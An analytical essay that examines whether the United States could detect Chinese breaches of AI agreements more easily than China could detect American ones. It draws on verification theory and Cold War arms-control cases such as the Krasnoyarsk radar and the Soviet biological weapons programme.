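# Asymmetric transparency between American and Chinese AI development

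## The claim and what it would have to show

Asymmetric transparency is a difference between two states in how likely outsiders are to learn what each is doing. In the debate over artificial intelligence, critics of agreements between the United States and China cite this difference as an argument against them. American AI companies face scrutiny from reporters, courts and securities regulators, and their employees leak, while Chinese companies work under a ruling party that controls the press and the courts. If both governments promised to limit part of AI development, critics argue, the world would soon hear of an American breach but might never hear of a Chinese one, so the promise would in practice constrain only the United States.

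Verification means checking whether a party is keeping its pledge. Some methods, such as inspections, need the other side's consent. A state can also monitor the other side without consent through its own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, which are together called national technical means.

How developers build and release AI affects what outsiders can check. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, usually measured in operations or chip-hours. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at the time. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test, while others sell access and keep the parameters to themselves. A developer can also use a model inside its own organisation before releasing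 it, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment, and it gives outsiders nothing to examine.

### The argument in steps

The critics' objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If the United States broke a pledge, outsiders would find out.
2. If China broke the same pledge, the breach would stay concealed.
3. No other source of information, from satellites to published models to spies, would close that gap.
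4. So an agreement would restrain only the United States.

The detection probability is the chance that someone would discover a breach, if one happened, within a stated time. The time limit matters because a training run might last three months, and by the time it was discovered two years later, the cheat would already have benefited. The critics' claim is about the gap between the American and Chinese probabilities. If, to use invented figures, an American breach had an 80% chance of coming out within a year and a Chinese one 20%, they would be right that the deal is lopsided. If the chances were 30% and 20%, their complaint would instead be that neither side could trust the other. The Chinese figure is the same in both cases, so evidence of Chinese secrecy can't distinguish them unless someone measures the American side as well.

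Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion requires two further assumptions. The first is that exposure would harm a government enough to change its behaviour. The second is that China wants to break the pledge, since a government that likes the terms may keep them even if nobody is watching.

### Dodge and Hochberg

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is the clearest recent statement of the case. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank where Michaela Dodge is a research scholar, published it in July. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind in foundation models (large general-purpose models) and the hardware to run them, so it gains when everyone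 else slows down.

Their premise about the United States is that Americans would obey the rules, "more or less", because treaties have the force of domestic law there. They say members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed them. They see the same pattern in nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union, where they say American institutions ruled out any American cheating while the agreements held.

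That is an argument about obedience, which is easy to confuse with the argument about exposure. Testing the first requires evidence that law really binds American laboratories and agencies, while testing the second requires evidence about who would learn of a breach and who would report it. Dodge and Hochberg argue only the first. They do not contend that reporters, leakers or company filings would reveal an American violation, and if they are right about obedience they hardly need to. But if they are wrong, because an administration reads a pledge narrowly or runs a classified programme around it, the case depends entirely on exposure, and the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

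Their argument about China does rest on visibility. They write that meaningful verification is "almost impossible against an adversary regime", because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change in inventory for an inspector to count. They argue that the competition depends on chip-hours, trained parameters, engineers and electricity, none of which they consider well suited to inspections or ceilings. By their own note, Claude 4.7, a model from the American developer Anthropic, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this passage, working from ideas that came out of a conversation with one of the authors, and the two then edited the text. The reasoning may still be right, but the passage cites no evidence for it.

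This reasoning also has very little to do with China. If switching a model from one use to another changes nothing an inspector could count, that is as true in Virginia as in Inner Mongolia. Any asymmetry must then come from employees who talk, courts that compel the release of documents, and companies that have to publish accounts.

Some of Dodge and Hochberg's own examples count against the transparency claim. They cite Singapore's prosecution of three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese public tenders in which at least eleven entities sought restricted American chips through cloud services. They use these cases to show how badly the export controls leak, but in both cases outsiders learned about Chinese conduct, in the second from documents that Chinese institutions had published themselves. Their other historical case is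 Germany after the Treaty of Versailles. As they say, the other parties knew about the violations but lacked the will to act, so better monitoring would not have helped. A reader could oppose an AI treaty for that reason and still reject the claim that Chinese breaches would stay hidden.

### Allies and an opponent

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion through a different argument. In June 2026 Anthropic had called for a way to slow frontier development jointly and verifiably. Goldstein cites the company's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Goldstein then turns to China, which Anthropic's analysis never names, and argues that its interest in safeguards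 is largely an interest in reducing the American advantage.

Anthropic's worry, however, is that a laboratory in any country could carry on in secret. Taken at face value, the warning supports the second premise but weakens the first, because an American company can also hide a training run unless something particular to the United States would reveal it.

A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) thinks limited agreements between the United States and China are possible, despite critics' objections. The critics argue that Beijing has a long record of dissembling in arms control and military communications, and would use talks as cover for complaints about export controls. The contributor concedes that they may be right and that verification is a problem for any deal, but argues that China has grown more attentive to AI risk, that the two governments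 have reached narrow agreements before, and that neither wants a terrorist group to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. The two governments might agree, for example, to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

According to this reply, the conclusion doesn't follow even if the three premises are true, because a state that wants the outcome will keep its pledge without being monitored. The reply is good when both states face the same danger, but much weaker for a cap on the size of the models either side may train, since the whole temptation there is to get ahead.

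### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing have so far made few promises that either could break. At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued a joint statement on the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons. The only round of AI talks that year, in Geneva, had achieved little. The ChinaFile contributor notes that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

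The subject came up again in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to cybersecurity to release publicly, and members of the Trump administration began to express some sympathy for regulation. In May, at a summit in Beijing, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume government talks on AI. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement but gave no details.

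In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry then announced that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a further round of dialogue in November. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence",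 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese state news agency kept calling it artificial intelligence in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides planned to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, the alert channel still had no public threshold. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

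Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both of them favoured "minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one American official's account of a conversation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue due that month, which the Reuters report does not mention.

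None of these understandings is a ratified treaty, so an American court would have nothing to enforce, which weakens Dodge and Hochberg's argument from law. Most are also too vague for anyone to say what would breach them.

### Four pledges and the traces they would leave

Testing the claim requires something more definite, and four sample pledges are enough. The second and third are more precise versions of what the governments have already announced.

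1. **A cap on training compute.** Neither country trains a model using more than a fixed number of operations.
2. **Notification of serious AI incidents.** Each government tells the other within a fixed time when an AI system in its country causes, or nearly causes, serious harm.
3. **Human control of nuclear-use decisions.** A person, and never an AI system, decides whether to use a nuclear weapon.
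4. **A limit on AI systems doing AI research.** Developers keep AI systems from doing more than a set part of the work of building their successors.

The cap is the easiest to observe, because a large training run needs many chips, and chips take up space, draw power and cost money. The compute in a run is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, a hundred thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would complete about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days. An outsider who can count the chips, or estimate their number from a building's power supply, can work out the largest training run the site could have completed in a given time.

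That figure is only a ceiling, because the same chips are also used to answer customers' queries. From above, a hall training a forbidden model looks much like one serving a permitted model. A developer could also spread a run over several sites so that none seems large enough. Dodge and Hochberg's point about inventories is strong here, but it does not make the cap unobservable. A country without enough chips cannot break a high cap anywhere, and acquiring them leaves evidence such as invoices, customs records and new substations.

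The other three pledges concern messages, procedures and software, which lack such physical bulk, so satellites are little use for detecting a breach. How much outsiders learn about a breach depends mostly on how many people know of it and how free they are to talk.

To prove that a government broke the notification pledge, an outsider has to show that an incident happened, that it was serious enough to count, and that the government knew and said nothing. Victims abroad may come forward if the harm reached them, but if a company contained the incident on its own servers, the evidence is in internal logs and the memory of the staff on duty. The company may not have told its own government either. Without an agreed threshold, a government that kept quiet can always say the event was too small to report.

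The evidence for the pledge on nuclear decisions is in command procedures and the software of classified systems. An engineer could change the relevant setting in an afternoon, and the change might make no visible difference until a war. The wording is also loose enough that an officer who has ninety seconds to approve a machine's recommendation technically counts as a human in control. American openness helps least with this pledge, because the United States guards its nuclear command systems as closely as anything it has.

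Breaking the limit on AI research would leave the least evidence. A laboratory could do it without new buildings or suppliers, by running internally deployed models on chips it already had. The evidence would be in its usage logs, its code repositories and its engineers' habits. Goldstein reports that, by Anthropic's figures for 2026, AI models write 80% of the company's code, and its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as two years earlier. But those figures are public because Anthropic chose to publish them. Unusually fast progress might eventually expose a cheating laboratory, but the laboratory could attribute it to better ideas or more chips, and a rival would have trouble proving otherwise. A limit would also be hard to write. If it counted lines of code, a laboratory could stay under it and still let its models choose which experiments to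 run.

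## Theories of openness, monitoring and cheating

Suppose a year passes and nobody reports a breach. Either both governments are keeping their pledge, or one of them is cheating undetected. How reassuring the lack of reports is depends on how likely a breach was beforehand (p) and how likely someone would have been to discover it (d, the detection probability).

Assume for now that false alarms never happen. Silence can then arise in two ways. Either a breach took place and escaped notice, which has probability p(1 − d), or no breach took place, which has probability 1 − p. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of a breach after a silent year is

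p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Nobody has measured these inputs for an AI agreement, so every value below is illustrative. If p, the initial chance of a breach, is 20% and d, the chance of detecting a breach within a year, is 90%, a year with no detected breach lowers the chance of a breach to 2.4%. If d is 30%, the chance falls only to 14.9%. The critics' complaint follows if d is 90% for the United States and 30% for China, because Beijing would then end the year almost sure of American compliance, while Washington would know little more about Chinese compliance than it did at the start.

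The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, p. Dodge and Hochberg are sure that China intends to cheat. An analyst who shares their view and sets p at 90% would think a breach 47% likely after a silent year, even with d at 90%. An analyst who starts at 5% ends at 3.6% with d at only 30%. These two could agree completely about Chinese secrecy and still disagree about the treaty. The two inputs are also linked, because a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

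### Adding up weak sources

The critics' third premise was that no other source would close the gap, but several weak sources can be effective together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds informants, intercepted communications and analysis of the power grid. Suppose five such sources each have a 30% chance of catching a breach, and that they fail independently. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they would detect about 83% of breaches. If none of them detected a breach, a 20% suspicion that one had occurred would fall to about 4%.

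That result depends heavily on the sources being independent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. A government that buried its chips beside such a reactor would hide them from both satellite and grid analysts. If 40% of breaches are invisible to all five sources, and each source catches half of the rest, each still finds 30% of breaches overall, but the five together find only 58%. Adding more sources with the same blind spot could not raise the total above 60%. An informant on the construction crew would help more than another satellite, because workers can report what satellites can't see.

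Chip counts give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden site. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them, and could probably trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is ten times the number in the earlier training example, but a cheat would have to gather all the missing chips in one place to build a site that large. Hiding even 100,000 would be difficult, but *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule it out. The odds depend on what intelligence agencies can do by combining their methods, which is hard to judge from public information.

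### The transparency-security trade-off

So far d has been fixed, but a government can raise it by letting inspectors in. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals who could check on each other would both save money by stopping. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why rivals so seldom stop, since a state can always dispel that fear by allowing inspections.

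Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. In each period, a cheat succeeds in arming with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects the attempt with probability τ. Let S be the total value that the deal creates compared with its collapse, and G the cheat's gain from being armed instead of punished. If cheating itself costs nothing, the watcher can deter it only when

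λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λG/S

The left side is the chance that cheating ends the deal, either because it succeeds and the new weapons become visible or because the other side detects it first. The right side is the temptation to cheat. With λ at 10% (again an illustration), τ must be at least 11% if G is twice S and 44% if G is five times S. Monitoring therefore has to be better when a country could gain more by cheating. Coe and Vaynman give the example that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. By the same reasoning, a generous cap on training compute should need less monitoring than a ban on something that could put one country permanently ahead.

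The model is somewhat too optimistic for AI because in it everyone learns immediately when a cheat has succeeded, whereas a laboratory could secretly use a forbidden AI system internally for months. If success can stay hidden, the watcher has to catch more attempts in progress.

The inequality sets a minimum level of openness. Coe and Vaynman's main point is that there is also a maximum. Inspectors who come to count one type of weapon may see others, find a base's weak points or recruit spies, and with enough access the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. This is the transparency-security trade-off. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of openness will satisfy both sides. Without the trade-off, their model always produces a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitored state can open up enough to make cheating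 pointless without losing anything.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who certify the amount of compute in an AI data centre could also learn what hardware is installed, where it is vulnerable and what security systems protect it.

Coe and Vaynman also compare two kinds of state. In one, a free press reports on military and economic affairs, and civilian firms own the sites that inspectors would visit. In the other, the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. The closed state faces a harsher trade-off because the same visit reveals more that outsiders did not already know. Asymmetric transparency therefore gives China a reason to refuse inspectors even if it intends to comply. The comparison only partly fits the United States and China, because companies build most frontier models in both countries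 and have trade secrets to protect.

Refusing inspections is therefore poor evidence of guilt. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden earlier programmes, so the lack of evidence for new ones did not reassure them. In the formula, they had set d close to zero, and when d is zero, a year without evidence of cheating does not change the level of suspicion.

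Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The findings imply that the trade-off was an obstacle in some very large cases, not that it caused 40% of the spending.

### Which technologies are hard to monitor

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, have explained why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing against a race to superintelligence, summarises the two variables they use. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, monitors need more access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, monitors with access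 see more information unrelated to what they are checking. Missiles in silos are easy to identify and are kept apart from ordinary industry, but a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets.

General-purpose AI does badly on both counts. As Dodge and Hochberg noted, an inspector has nothing to count when someone switches a model from one use to another, and ministries, banks and armies may all run it on similar chips. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that controls on AI in general are unlikely to succeed but makes an exception for the development of superintelligence, meaning AI strong enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage. Developing it would require the largest data centres, which an observer could tell apart from most civilian ones. Nothing in the economy would depend on a system that did not yet exist, and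 governments could keep the training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

The paper concedes that the exception would be weaker if developers spread training over many sites or used much more efficient algorithms. The exception also requires developers to keep the clusters separate, which they may have little commercial reason to do.

The sample pledges have the same two problems. The limit on AI research would be hard to verify because a model fixing a bug in a customer's product would leave almost the same logs as one fixing a bug in its successor's training code, and those logs are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Incident notification has a milder version of the secrecy problem, since an honest report also reveals to a rival where a system is weak.

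*The Manhattan Trap* argues that monitoring of superintelligence development could be far from perfect and still be good enough. In its illustrative game, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival is doing the same exceeds one in nine. If the lone racer got 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so even a state that trusted its rival would race unless cheating were penalized. The paper defends the low number because a lone racer risks war, loss of control over its own system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Anyone who thinks the winner would be safe and permanently dominant would choose the higher number. Monitoring can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what superintelligence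 would do.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Vaynman doubts that new technology can resolve the tradeoff between transparency and security by letting states see more while sending fewer people inside. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of her Harvard seminar, the information a state uses to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets. AI, tiny satellites and autonomous vehicles improve the monitoring state's view of both compliance and those other capabilities or targets.

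*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August article in War on the Rocks, applies this to AI and argues that the problems make one another worse. Its test case is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would compare their reports with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong.

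Better monitoring can leave less room for a deal. Even honest, narrow reports could, over time, show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could show how reliable the country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, they might reveal when the next model is due. AI makes such inferences easier, and the monitored government must also consider what future systems could extract from data stored today, so it restricts the reports. Less detailed reports leave more doubt about whether someone has split a large run into several small ones. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand more intrusive access, which makes the original fear of spying worse.

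Daley proposes slowing the loop by letting the monitored side check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but acknowledges that whether this can work against a hostile state is conjecture. The loop itself is also theoretical, and no one has observed it in an AI agreement. It is plausible because each step requires only ordinary caution.

The argument does not depend on one of the parties being a dictatorship. American laboratories have as much reason as Chinese ones to hide the rhythm of their experiments, and perhaps more while they are ahead. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little incentive to join a monitoring agreement. The United States could therefore be an obstacle to monitoring as well as a victim of its absence.

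### Do democracies give themselves away?

The critics assume that the United States could not hide a breach, more because its society is open than because sensors would detect it. For decades, political scientists have debated the related question of whether democracies reveal their intentions more reliably than other states.

Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, compared two views of how democracy affects threats of war. The first holds that elections make war politically risky, so a democracy's threats are easier to doubt. The second holds that elections and open debate reveal a government's real intentions. An opposition party has good reason to say so when the public won't support a war, which makes bluffing difficult, and a free press lets foreigners follow the debate. If democracies bluff less, the countries they threaten should resist less often. Schultz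 found this pattern in militarised disputes from 1816 to 1980. Replacing a non-democratic challenger with a democratic one reduced the chance of a military response by about as much as turning a minor power into a major one.

Democracies might choose to threaten countries that were unlikely to fight back. Schultz tested for this and tentatively ruled it out, but cautioned that the results don't conclusively prove either view. A bigger difficulty for an AI agreement is that opposition parties can argue about a threat because it is public, but can't denounce a secret breach, such as a training run they don't know about.

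Some evidence suggests that democracies benefit from institutions that disclose their secrets later. Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, found that democracies were more likely to win international disputes if they had freedom of information laws covering national security, legislative oversight and a free press. The idea is that a government can act in secret now because the public expects to learn the truth afterwards. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) noted that success in disputes is not direct evidence that such governments keep secrets better. Helga Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, observes in a review of Colaresi's later book that oversight bodies mostly examine surveillance of a state's own citizens and rarely foreign policy.

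Colaresi's argument matters here because the detection probability covers only detection within a time limit. Disclosure ten years later might deter an official who worries about reputation, but it would not help a rival who needed to know within the year. An American breach could be likely to come out eventually but unlikely to come out in time.

Openness can also mislead. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises between 1812 and 1969 in which neither side wanted war, and found that transparency often made matters worse, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*. In 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had plenty of Israeli news to read. The press played up belligerent statements and reported a divided public, and Nasser picked out what confirmed his existing view that he could safely prolong the crisis. Seven cases are too few to establish how often this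 happens, and Finel and Lord still think transparency may be good on balance. Casler and Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, use India's negotiations with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965 to show how a government's own bureaucracy can also garble the signals it sends.

If false alarms are possible, the probability that a reported breach is real is pd / [pd + (1 − p)f], where f is the chance of a false alarm in a year without a breach. Suppose p is still 20%, and American openness gives a d of 80% but also an f of 20%, because of disgruntled employees, partisan claims and misread documents. Only half of reported American breaches would then be real. If China had a d of 20% and an f of 1%, reports of Chinese breaches would be rare, but 83% of them would be right. Beijing would hear far more about American conduct than Washington would about Chinese conduct, but would have to work out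 which reports were true. Rumours about a closed country can also be plentiful, however, and a higher f would quickly make reports of Chinese breaches less reliable.

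## The Cold War record

Americans made the same argument about the Soviet Union for decades, first as a reason to demand inspections and later as a reason to distrust treaties. Since 1989, defectors, former Soviet officials and declassified files have made it possible to check parts of the argument.

### From Open Skies to SALT

In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, delivered on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph them. He argued that disarmament without reciprocal inspection made war more likely. He also admitted that American experts knew of no inspection method that could confirm the elimination of nuclear weapons or establish what a country really spent on arms.

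This offer, known as Open Skies, had equal terms, but the Soviet Union would have given up more secrecy, because foreigners could already learn a great deal about American bases from maps, newspapers and budget hearings. Moscow never accepted it, according to History.com's *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*. The year after the offer, American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet territory without permission.

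Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought the debate put too much weight on catching cheats. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) summarises at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the cheat risks little if the injured country merely rearms to where it would have been without a treaty.

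Suppose a country gains G if it cheats undetected and loses P if it is caught. If the probability of detection is d, the country gains on average by cheating when (1 − d)G is greater than dP. If P is zero, it gains on average at any d below 100%. If d is 90%, a penalty slightly above a ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating, but if d is 30%, the penalty has to be more than 2.3 times the gain. Iklé doubted that democracies would impose large penalties, because their own voters would have to pay for more weapons and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

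Amrom Katz, who had run the verification section of the American arms control agency, addressed the other half of the problem in a 1979 monograph. The United States and the Soviet Union had just finished negotiating SALT II, their second treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* quotes Katz's best-known line, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". The line is true by definition and would also be true of the Americans, or of a country with nothing to hide. It is a good warning against treating a clean record as proof of compliance, but not evidence of cheating.

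Katz also pointed out, according to *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?* (Moss, 1979), that the first SALT treaty limited missile launchers because the Americans had no way to count missiles. Satellites could, however, see silos. Congressman Les Aspin was more confident, arguing in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (Aspin, 1979) that American surveillance could detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage by breaking the treaty. He and Katz could both be right, because a small violation might escape notice without changing the military balance.

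The clearest Cold War statement of asymmetric transparency came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987) argued that America's open and adversarial politics forced Washington to comply with treaties, and that Moscow could check its compliance "merely by following the U.S. media, public debate, and congressional hearings". Washington could not be as confident in Moscow, given Soviet secrecy and past violations. Unlike Dodge and Hochberg, who use this history mainly to argue that Americans obey treaties, Dewey also claimed that an American breach would be easy to see.

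### A radar too big to hide

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Its negotiators paid particular attention to large radars. A government could stockpile interceptors in secret and deploy them quickly, but a radar able to guide them took five to seven years to build, in full view of satellites. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, facing outward.

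The Soviet leadership reportedly decided in 1979 to build a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), construction probably began in 1981 or 1982, and American intelligence discovered the site in July 1983. The finished receiver building was 270 feet tall and 500 feet long. Dewey put the delay in discovering the site at about 18 months and attributed it to analysts having no reason to search that region. They still found the radar years before it could have worked.

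The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but its design and position made that implausible. In January 1984 Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report on seven suspected kinds of Soviet violation, which said the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). A year later, his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* dropped the qualification. It also said the administration was keeping some other compliance issues secret, so even the public record of Soviet cheating was incomplete by American choice. After another report in December 1985, the Soviet news agency dismissed its charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*.

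Moscow in turn said that American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England were illegal because neither stood on the edge of American territory. Washington replied that both sites predated the treaty and that it was only modernising them. The radars' locations were well known, but the two governments still disagreed about whether the radars breached the treaty.

In September 1989, six years after the United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the radar a clear violation of the ABM Treaty. Koch and colleagues attribute the Soviet reversal to steady American pressure and Gorbachev's wish for better relations.

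The Krasnoyarsk case supports Iklé's argument more than the claim that closed states can hide. Former Soviet officials told researchers that Moscow had first considered a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, but that permafrost would have made construction there difficult and expensive. They knew Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty and expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality. Koch and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter them.

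The American response gave the Soviets little reason to reconsider. In October 1983 the national security adviser sent Reagan a senator's article on Soviet noncompliance, with a memo whose subject line ended "So What?" (Clark 1983, *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*). The administration never adopted a penalty aimed specifically at the radar. In March 1987 it declared compliance with past treaties "an essential prerequisite for future arms control agreements", but it signed a new agreement nine months later. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) still complains that Washington protects the negotiating process by avoiding serious action on violations.

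American officials also disagreed about how much the violation mattered. Some in the Defense Department thought the site suited a nationwide missile defence. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) judged that the radar was a clear breach but would not have given the Soviets a significant ability to shoot down American missiles. Hafemeister, a physicist, had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

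### A weapons programme inside ordinary laboratories

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention banned developing or possessing biological weapons from 1975, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviets expanded their programme anyway. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did legitimate pharmaceutical work.

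An early clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme's scale. By then the breach had lasted at least 14 years. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. That year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States and added much more detail.

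Satellite photographs could not have shown whether the Soviet biological laboratories were violating the convention, because their equipment had civilian uses and the convention allows small quantities of dangerous agents for protective research. Outsiders needed someone from inside to tell them what the staff were making and why. The Krasnoyarsk radar was easier to judge because its violation consisted of its position and direction, which a satellite could photograph.

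Reagan's 1984 report correctly stated that the Soviets had an offensive biological programme, a firmer finding than the one it made about the radar. But it also accused them of helping to supply toxins used as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The administration failed to persuade most allies of these "Yellow Rain" allegations, and Roberts writes that many concluded they couldn't trust the Americans to keep their evidence straight.

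After the defections, the United States, Britain and Russia set up a joint process of visits and explanations to bring Russia into compliance. It gradually stopped in the 1990s without opening Russia's military biological laboratories to the Americans or the British. The biological breach was more dangerous than the one at Krasnoyarsk, took far longer to prove and was never as clearly resolved.

American openness did not reassure the Soviet side either. Richard Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States dismantled its programme. Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the announcement was a trick. By his account, he changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991, whereas Dewey's theory implies that reading American newspapers should have been enough.

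### What secrecy made Americans imagine

Before the 1960 election, American politicians argued about a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* reported that the United States had three of these missiles ready to fire and that one guess in Washington was that the Soviets had ten. The alarm was about how fast the Soviet total would grow. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet production, and Americans had trouble contradicting him because they could not see the factories.

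Spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 missile launchers, and the United States already had more. Soviet secrecy had hidden this weakness and led the Americans to build faster to overcome a Soviet lead that did not exist.

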